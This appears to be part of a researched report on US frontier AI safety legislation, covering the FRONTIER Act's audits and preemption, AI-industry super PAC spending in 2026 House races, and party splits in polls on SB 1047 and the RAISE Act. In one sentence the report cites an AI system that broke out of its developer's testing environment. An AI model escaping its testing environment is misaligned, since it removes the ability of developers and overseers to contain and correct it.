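| | SB 53 (California) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of catastrophe | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1bn damage | Same |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500m yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50m revenue and at least $1bn spent on AI development in three years |
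| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, meeting federal minimum requirements |
| Outside audit | None | Yearly |
| Continuing outside assessment | None | For developers with over $5bn revenue and at least $10bn AI spending in three years |
| Power to stop a model | None | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m per violation per day; $10m per day for breaking an emergency order |
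| Who can enforce it | State attorney general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

The federal bill is much stricter than SB 53. Independent organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

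The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it after a new finding. Someone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in its summary as the laws the clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own agencies.

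Some parts of the state laws might survive. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California could argue that employees keep the rights SB 53 gives them. It is also unclear how "new" applies to a law already in force when Congress acts. The sponsors named SB 53, so they plainly intend to override it, but a court would look first at the text.

The clause also protects anyone who builds an AI model from the state laws, including developers too small to be covered by the federal duties that would replace them. The Commerce Department could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. If researchers found a way to train dangerous models cheaply, neither California nor the department could extend these duties to the companies using that method without a new act of Congress.

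ARI, Carson's group, objected that states would lose their powers at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill's text supports this concern, since even the duty to publish a safety plan would begin a year after the bill became law. ARI also warned that the clause might affect laws protecting patients and consumers. This warning has some basis too, because the section on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. The list of powers that states keep would reduce that problem but might not remove it.

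### Safety rules or who makes them?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors talked about catastrophic risk much as Scott Wiener and Andrew Gounardes had. Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Franklin defended the bill on the grounds that it covered only a few very large developers, which was also Wiener's answer to the complaint about startups.

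The "patchwork" argument also had Democratic support. Peters, one of the Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, said the bill would provide uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". He had argued that year that Congress should set such rules, so his position had changed little.

These six members disagreed with the states mostly about who should write the rules. They accepted California's definition of catastrophic risk and Illinois's audits, and their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let state attorneys general enforce it. But the sponsors are only six of the House's 435 members, and introducing a bill requires no votes. As of September, the bill was still in committee.

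The White House's record fits this explanation less well. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state safety rules without replacing them, and officials called Utah's Republican-written frontier bill "unfixable". If they had objected only to blue states' power, they could have welcomed a Republican version of the same rules. They may have objected to any state acting alone, but in 2025 they also showed little interest in requiring the same duties nationally.

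Cruz came closer to Obernolte's position in 2026. By September he was negotiating with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill on catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled their main disagreement, which was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts.

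### Trump's remarks in the fall of 2026

Trump's statements about AI were inconsistent. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Obernolte and Trahan responded to it in a joint statement on October 1, listed in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Press Releases*. On October 4 Trump created a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

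In early November, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A Republican legislator looking to him for guidance could have found support for voting either way on a federal safety bill.

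The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Any such law would probably still need Trump's signature, and Democrats would have to decide whether to give up state laws their own party had passed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, was still fighting federal preemption and argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

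## What happened when the bills' authors ran for Congress?

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the US House in November 2026. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for the House that June. Two rival networks of super PACs, each with donors from a leading AI company, spent $21.3 million supporting or attacking Bores. Neither network is known to have spent on that scale for or against Wiener.

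| Contest (2026) | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco primary, June 2 | Wiener 41%, Connie Chan about 29%, Saikat Chakrabarti nearly 15% (early count) | Wiener ahead by about 12 points |
| San Francisco general election, November 3 | Wiener 55.5%, Chan 44.5% (when Chan conceded) | Wiener won by 11 points |
| Manhattan Democratic primary, June 23 | Micah Lasher 39%, Bores 35% (85% counted) | Bores lost by about 4 points |

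The June figures for San Francisco come from *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026), and the November figures come from *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026). The Manhattan count is from the Associated Press, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

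Both districts are safely Democratic, so the choice in each was effectively between Democrats. Only registered Democrats could vote in the Manhattan primary. In California, the top two candidates in the June primary advance to the general election regardless of party, and in San Francisco both were Democrats. The results can therefore show how Democrats differ over AI, but not whether Democratic and Republican voters disagree about it.

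### Wiener's campaign in San Francisco

Wiener ran for the seat that Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047. According to Ballotpedia, she endorsed Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, on May 18. State Attorney General Rob Bonta endorsed Wiener. Pelosi's endorsement is weak evidence of a dispute over AI, because the candidates had many other issues to disagree about. Chan said she was running for people who felt "priced out" of the city.

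AI was one of several themes in Scott Wiener's campaign. In one message, the campaign promised to "deliver on affordability, AI safety, and standing up to Trump" and complained that Washington had refused to put any real limit on AI companies. The message also covered health care, housing and immigration.

Chan's campaign attacked Wiener for being too close to the AI industry. According to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026), Wiener's campaign released a chatbot in August to criticize Chan's record by answering questions about it, then lost control of what the chatbot said. Chan's spokesperson Ian Krager told the local news site 48 Hills (2026) that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI". The 48 Hills writer, whose daughter worked for Chan's campaign, judged that the chatbot misrepresented Chan's record.

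Krager's accusation fits poorly with Wiener's two frontier bills, which much of the industry had fought. But it suggests that Chan's campaign thought it would gain more among San Francisco voters by linking Wiener to AI companies than by calling his bills too strict.

Most of the known outside money in the race had little to do with AI. Families for an Affordable SF, a super PAC, had spent more than $260,000 supporting Wiener by the end of March, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess*. Super PACs generally may not coordinate with candidates, but a 2024 change in campaign finance law made it easier for them to plan voter outreach together, and this one did so with Wiener's campaign.

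Chakrabarti put nearly $10 million of his own money into the primary. After losing, he turned his campaign committee into a PAC to support Chan, according to OccupySF's *Chakrabarti offers 220 jobs backing Chan congressional bid*. Mission Local (2026) reported that the candidates' supporters were arguing about money from pro-Israel groups in the last days before the primary.

### Bores's campaign in Manhattan

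AI was much more important in Bores's race. According to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), Bores ran to succeed Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring and had endorsed Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, in February. The eight candidates also included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and George Conway, a lawyer known for opposing President Trump.

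In November 2025, Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI executives and investors, named Bores as its first target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said the attack would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Bores also campaigned on the super PAC's opposition. A week before the primary, Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that his victory would show other politicians "that the spending can be withstood".

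Bores also had to defend himself against the charge that he was too close to technology companies. In a June 4 debate, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the companies that supported him, according to Fortune (2026).

Employees of five large technology companies gave Bores's campaign about $357,000 in 122 contributions by early June, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* run by Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics. Anthropic employees gave $186,000, and OpenAI employees gave $57,500 even though their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores. These contributions are evidence that some people in the industry wanted regulation, but they also made Lasher's charge easier to believe.

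### Who funds the two networks

The two networks disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI and whether states should be able to regulate it. The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that their rivalry "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that rewards friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against those who favor strict rules. Citation Needed, White's research project on political spending, reports that the group wants a single federal AI framework that would override stronger state rules. The group's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told Axios that it supports candidates who want such a framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

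The super PAC Leading the Future passes money to two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. The network's main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. They had given it $125 million by the fall of 2026, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings examined by Koltai (2026) in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

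The opposing network is built around Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It favors AI safety rules and opposes federal efforts to cancel state AI laws. It has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, and a bipartisan one called Public First. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This figure is hard to check because the group does not have to disclose its donors.

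Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) incorrectly reported that the first gift would support candidates. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*) that the company had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Anthropic (2026) later said that neither gift could be used to influence an election at any level of government.

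Anthropic's money can still affect elections despite the restriction. Under the usual reading of US tax rules, a nonprofit of this kind must spend less than half its money on campaigns. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost as much from other donors on elections. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can use it for campaigns.

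Other companies have also funded political groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The center campaigns for stricter limits on political money.

### How much did each side spend on Bores?

The spending began slowly. By mid-February Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had just announced $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's tracker shows the position in early June:

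| Group | Position on Bores | Spent by June 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $4.17m |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For | $3.01m |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90m |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58m |

More than half of the money came in the last three weeks. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent a total of $21.3 million on Bores. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all congressional primaries.

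Sledge does not divide this total into attacks and support. Citation Needed's tracker shows that Leading the Future's network had spent $8.0 million against Democrats nationwide by July 9, two weeks after the primary, so it cannot have spent more than that against Bores. If both figures are complete, at least $13.3 million of the total supported him. Jobs and Democracy had spent only about $3.9 million by June 9 (FEC (2026)), so most of its support must have come in the final two weeks.

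By this estimate, groups that favored AI safety rules probably spent considerably more than the attacks on Bores cost, though those attacks were large for a House primary. This doesn't fit the common picture of an industry overwhelming its critic. Several reports focused on the attempt to defeat Bores, including *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), published on the day of the primary.

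Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City, put $10 million behind Lasher, according to Fortune (2026). With that money included, Bores no longer had a clear advantage in outside spending. City & State (2026) reported that super PACs made the primary the city's most expensive that year.

### What the advertisements said

Leading the Future opposed Bores because of his position on AI, but one of its main advertisements against him was about immigration. Think Big spent about $326,000 early in 2026 on television and online ads about his time at Palantir, a data company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In the ads, Think Big claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores's campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the claims "false and defamatory".

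A group that wants lighter AI regulation probably doesn't object to Palantir selling software to the government. It chose the subject because Manhattan Democrats dislike ICE, which suggests that its strategists did not expect voters there to turn against Bores for writing the RAISE Act.

Both networks followed the same practice elsewhere. Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI at all:

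- Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he had "fought back against MAGA".
- American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".
- Public First's two party arms supported a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, in Texas, with opposite messages about Trump.

An exception was an ad from Public First Action itself, which asked people in New Jersey to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards" but did not tell them how to vote.

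A simple explanation for the ads is that few voters choose a candidate because of frontier AI rules, even if many like the idea. Leading the Future would have had good reason to run ads against the RAISE Act if AI safety had been unpopular among Democrats, and Public First would have had good reason to mention AI safety in every ad if it had been a strong reason to vote for someone. But campaigns pick whichever message they think will move undecided voters, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what most voters believe.

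### How the networks divided money between the parties

Each network supported candidates of both parties. Citation Needed's totals for congressional races up to July 9 were:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $7.2m | $15.6m |
| Against Democrats | $8.0m | $0 |
| For Republicans | $9.3m | $4.7m |
| Against Republicans | $0 | $0.1m |

Public First's network appears to have favored Democrats by more than three to one, but most of that difference came from Bores's race. If the network spent about $13.3 million on him, only about $2.3 million went to all other Democrats, half of what it spent on Republicans. The estimate is rough because some of the $13.3 million may have come from allied groups.

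Leading the Future split its support more evenly between the parties but spent nothing against Republicans. According to Koltai, it had given $20 million to each of its party arms by the fall. The balance differed by state, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in Texas it had spent only in support of Republicans by mid-March.

The best-known Republican Public First Action helped was Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, according to Reuters. She had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium but had not written a frontier bill, so the group was rewarding her more for defending state power than for supporting catastrophic-risk rules.

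The federal totals cover only congressional races, so they don't show whether either network helped or attacked Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier bill, in his state Senate primary. According to those totals, Leading the Future had not attacked any Republican running for Congress by early July. Its one major attack was on a Democrat, which may have made frontier regulation look more like a Democratic cause than the rest of its spending suggests.

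### Did the spending work?

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. Every candidate backed by Public First Action except Bores had won.

These records are weak evidence of influence. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that a super PAC can raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

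Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. By October 26, it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, though its network still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* summarizes an analysis by Sledge, who found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Sledge argued that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming.

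In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The national swing to the Democrats better explains these losses, since it would have hurt those Republicans whoever paid for their ads.

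Bores's defeat is just as hard to explain. He lost by about 4 points, so the attacks would have decided the race if they moved slightly more than 2 in every 100 voters from him to Lasher. Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's money could also have moved that many. Fortune reported that observers had expected Lasher to win anyway.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin had an interest in saying so, and Bores's rise may also have had other causes, since most candidates become better known during a campaign and he had millions of dollars in supportive advertising. Still, Vlasto did not claim credit for the defeat when Axios asked him about it.

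Wiener's victory is also a poor test. He had represented San Francisco in the state Senate since 2016 and led in the primary by about 12 points, so he might have won without writing any AI bill. The two results do show that a candidate could write a frontier AI bill and still win, or nearly win, among Democratic voters. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

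Leading the Future's spending against Bores may have affected politicians more than voters. It could have served as a warning to them even if it did not change the result. It did not stop the governors of New York and Illinois, who both signed their states' laws after the group had named Bores as a target. Any deterrent effect would be easier to see in states where a legislator considered writing a frontier bill and decided against it, but such decisions rarely leave a public record.

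## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about these bills?

Democratic voters supported the frontier bills more than Republican voters did, but in five polls with results by party, more Republicans favored the bill than opposed it. Support for California's SB 1047 was 9 to 27 points higher among Democratic voters than among Republican voters, compared with a 69-point gap between the parties' legislators in the Assembly.

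These polls need careful reading because groups that wanted the bills to pass ran or commissioned most of them. Total support for SB 1047 also ranged from 28% to 78%, depending on what information the question included.

### Who ran the polls?

Pollsters asked about SB 1047 at least eight times in 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, an official backer of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), according to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. Economic Security Project Action, another backer, commissioned a national poll, YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

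The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants the government to regulate AI aggressively, ran four more polls, including AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) from July and AIPI's *Poll* from early August. AIPI's director wrote the questions for the last one, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who was skeptical of AI regulation.

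On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, summarized in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024).

The firm Beacon Research conducted the only poll on New York's RAISE Act. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), an article labeled "sponsored content", reports the results. Shelter heads the firm and has long worked for the campaign committee of New York's Assembly Democrats.

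The table's last column is Democratic support minus Republican support. It counts undecided people as not supporting the bill, so this gap resembles the party gap among all members of a legislature.

| Poll | Dates | Sample and margin of error | What people heard about the bill | Support | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22, 2024 | 800 likely voters, ±3.5 | Safety duties only | 77% | 82% | 73% | 9 |
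| AIPI | July 9, 2024 | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Duties, liability and both sides' arguments | 59% | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| AIPI | August 4–5, 2024 | 1,000 voters, ±4.9 | The bill as then written | 65% | 72% | 57% | 15 |
| Rosenblatt | August 9–12, 2024 | 1,005 likely voters, ±3.1 | Costs only | 28% | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| YouGov | September 11–13, 2024 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | Safety duties only | 78% | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
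| AIPI, with Ball | September 13–14, 2024 | 1,018 likely voters, ±3.5 | Duties and both sides' arguments | 62% | 68% | 53% | 15 |
| Shelter (RAISE Act) | May 15–20, 2025 | 1,002 registered voters, ±3.5 | Safety duties, in his summary | 84% | 87% | 82% | 5 |

Two other polls measured support for SB 1047. Support was 70% in the AIPI poll released in late August 2024, according to The American Prospect, and 75% among Latino voters in California in a Latino Community Foundation poll cited in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

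The margins of error in the table apply to whole samples. Republicans are about a quarter of California's registered voters, and if they made up the same share of each sample, their margin is about twice as large, or roughly ±10 points in AIPI's July poll and ±7 in David Binder Research's May poll. The margins for the gaps between the parties are larger still. If Democrats made up about 45% of each sample, the margin is about ±13 points for the 27-point gap in July and ±9 for the 9-point gap in May. Democrats were almost certainly more supportive than Republicans in July, but the May poll is also consistent with hardly any difference.

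Shelter's 84% total is also hard to reconcile with his figures for racial and ethnic groups. He reports support from 90% of white voters, 97% of Black voters and 79% of Hispanic voters. Weighted by these groups' rough shares of the New York electorate, those figures average about 89%, so support among everyone else would have to be far lower to bring the total down to 84%.

### How wording changed the answers

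David Binder Research told poll respondents that companies would have to test powerful AI systems before releasing them. It said that if a system could help shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or be held accountable by the attorney general. It did not mention any costs or opponents. YouGov used nearly the same description four months later and got nearly the same result.

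AIPI's July question added opponents' arguments that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small developers hardest. Support was lower than in the May poll, by 11 points among Democrats and 29 points among Republicans. Some of that difference may come from the samples, since David Binder Research drew its respondents from the voter file and AIPI used web panels.

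A comparison within the July poll avoids this difficulty, because the same people answered every question:

| What AIPI asked about in July 2024 | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown capability | 79% | 70% | 9 |
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 83% | 66% | 17 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 80% | 63% | 17 |
| A new Frontier Model Division | 68% | 36% | 32 |
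| The whole bill, with both sides' arguments | 71% | 44% | 27 |

Most Republicans liked the safety duties but were much less supportive of the new state office that would enforce them. The Siena Research Institute, which has no stake in AI policy, found a similar pattern in New York. Its *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) did not ask about the RAISE Act but asked 800 registered voters about other bills that had just passed. Making state agencies disclose their use of AI had the support of 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Giving the attorney general more power to sue businesses had the support of 80% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans. Republican voters seem to have disliked new enforcement powers more than rules about AI.

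Poll results also depended on whether respondents could answer "not sure." YouGov asked whether Newsom should sign SB 1047 or reject it, with no third choice, and 80% said he should sign. In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto, and 34% were unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents, 79% wanted him to sign. The two polls covered different populations, but the "not sure" option may explain almost all of the apparent 28-point difference.

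Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" among the public. That claim fits the May poll but fits poorly with the July poll, in which Republicans favored the bill by only 44% to 33%.

### The dispute over the Chamber's poll

Just before the final votes on SB 1047, Politico's California newsletter reported a Chamber of Commerce poll in which 46% of likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. The full results appeared later, and The American Prospect published the question. Respondents had read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. The description contained nothing about safety or catastrophes. In the previous question, Rosenblatt had told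 respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

Wiener called this "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". Teri Olle of Economic Security California, which backed the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill thought it "really badly biased" and was surprised that opposition was only 46%. Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the bill's financial penalties. Rosenblatt had not commented when the article appeared.

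Davis's point about the agency was reasonable, since the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division when the interviews took place. The point about startups is harder to defend because, according to The American Prospect, the bill's $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated cost of any known model at the time.

Critics had also complained about the polls that favored the bill, and AIPI and Ball ran their joint poll in response to both complaints. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, calls the poll an adversarial collaboration. The poll question mentioned safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would hurt open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.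 Respondents favored the bill 62% to 25%, close to the 65% to 25% that AIPI had found on its own in August.

That is the best single estimate of California opinion on SB 1047, because a skeptic of the bill helped write the question. But support was not firm. After hearing more of each side's arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents.

### State laws or federal law?

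Voters' answers about which government should regulate AI depend just as much on how the question is worded. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes the group's national poll of 1,022 voters, which is included in the table.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | California should lead, or should avoid harsh regulation | 57% to 16% |
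| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | Federal level or state level | 51% to 25% |
| AIPI, with Ball, September 2024 | California should lead if Congress does nothing, or leave AI to the federal government | 47% to 34% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Both states and the federal government should regulate | 73% in favor |

These results are more consistent than they seem, because many people would prefer a federal law but would accept a state law if Congress doesn't act, and would be content to have both. Whether California should lead was one of the questions that most divided the parties in AIPI's July poll, with 71% of Democrats saying it should, compared with 38% of Republicans.

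Common Sense Media found that 59% of voters opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republican voters opposed it by 50% to 31%, even though House Republicans had voted for the budget bill that contained it. When told that blocking state laws could weaken protections for children online, 68% of Republican voters agreed that Congress should not block them. This appeal to child safety raised the share of Republicans siding with the states by 18 points, which may help explain why Republican sponsors in Utah and Tennessee relied on it so much.

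Polls taken during the second preemption attempt in late 2025 focused on Democrats. *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, from the progressive group Demand Progress, reports that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, gives lower figures of 56% and 62% for a similar question. Both results indicate that Democratic voters sided with the states, but the gap between the parties cannot be calculated without Republican figures.

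### Did the gap grow after the federal dispute began?

There is no sign that it did, though the evidence is thin. None of these polls repeats an earlier question about a frontier bill in a way that allows comparing each party's voters before and after May 2025, when the House passed the moratorium.

A national poll from April 2025 is a rough starting point. It found that 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and that Republicans and Democrats were about equally apprehensive about AI's effects. The researchers who ran the poll reported these results in the Cobb County Courier article *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

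The best evidence from California is that summer's *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025). YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults between June 27 and July 24, with a margin of error of ±3.4 points. Unlike most of the SB 1047 polls, the survey did not come from a group campaigning for or against a bill. Californians wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm, which is close to what SB 53 required. They also wanted government, industry, universities and civil society to work together nationally on safety rules, and the parties differed only slightly on this. Democrats were more inclined than Republicans to put safety ahead of innovation.

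Republicans and Democrats did disagree about other AI policies in the same survey. For example, 79% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans supported protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI.

Later polls also found Republicans favoring regulation. In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow. A Fox News poll asked whether regulation should put the public's interests or innovation first, and 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public. The gap is small, but the question is so general that a supporter of the moratorium could have chosen the public too.

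In July 2026, as the Massachusetts Senate prepared to debate safety-plan requirements for major AI developers, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that three quarters of the state's voters favored the proposals. That total doesn't show whether Republicans agreed, but it would be hard to reach if they were strongly opposed and independents were divided.

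### Comparing voters with legislators

AIPI's July 2024 poll is the most useful one to compare with a legislative vote because it gives support and opposition for each party. Among Democrats, 71% supported SB 1047 and 10% opposed it. Among Republicans, 44% supported it and 33% opposed it. Excluding the undecided, 88% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported the bill, a gap of about 31 points.

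The matching figures for legislators come from the roll call of August 28, 2024, in the California State Assembly's journal:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters with an opinion | 88% | 57% | 31 |
| Assembly members who voted | 87% | 18% | 69 |
| All voters polled | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| All Assembly members | 74% | 12% | 62 |

Democratic legislators matched Democratic voters almost exactly, but Republican legislators were much less favorable than Republican voters. The poll's margin of error for Republicans is large, but it can't account for the 39-point gap between Republican legislators and voters who took a position.

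The poll and the vote are not perfectly comparable. Wiener softened the bill between the two, but that should have made Republican legislators more favorable to it. Republican voters in the districts that Assembly Republicans represent may also be more conservative than those in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

AIPI also asked how people's own representatives should vote. Among Republicans, 39% wanted a yes vote, 25% wanted a no vote, and 36% were unsure. A Republican legislator who voted no therefore went against the most common view among Republican voters, though well under half of them held it.

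New York had no such difference. Shelter found a 5-point gap among voters, and the gap in the state Senate was −3 points. California's Senate also matched the public when it voted unanimously for the whistleblower version of SB 53. Klaus and colleagues found large majorities for protecting whistleblowers that summer.

### Why would legislators divide more than voters?

Voters and legislators most likely differed because they were judging different things. Voters read a few sentences about preventing disasters, while legislators also had to vote on the penalties, the paperwork and the new state office, after hearing from the companies that would have to comply. The difference mattered to Republicans in the July poll, where their support fell from 66% for safety measures to 44% for the whole bill presented with its critics' arguments.

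Most voters had also probably never heard of the bills. No published figure from these polls shows how many people knew of SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act before a pollster described it. Rosenblatt found that 87% had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but this doesn't measure awareness of the bills. The share of undecided people is an indirect measure of that awareness. Even after reading a description and answering ten questions about SB 1047, 38% of respondents in July could not say how their representative should vote. For 47%, a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote. The polls are therefore fairly good evidence that Republican voters would accept such a law, but poor evidence that they would punish a legislator for opposing it.

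Shelter found a much stronger result in New York, where 64% of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act. People answer this kind of question easily and often forget it by election day. The AI groups' own advertisements in 2026 seldom relied on the subject.

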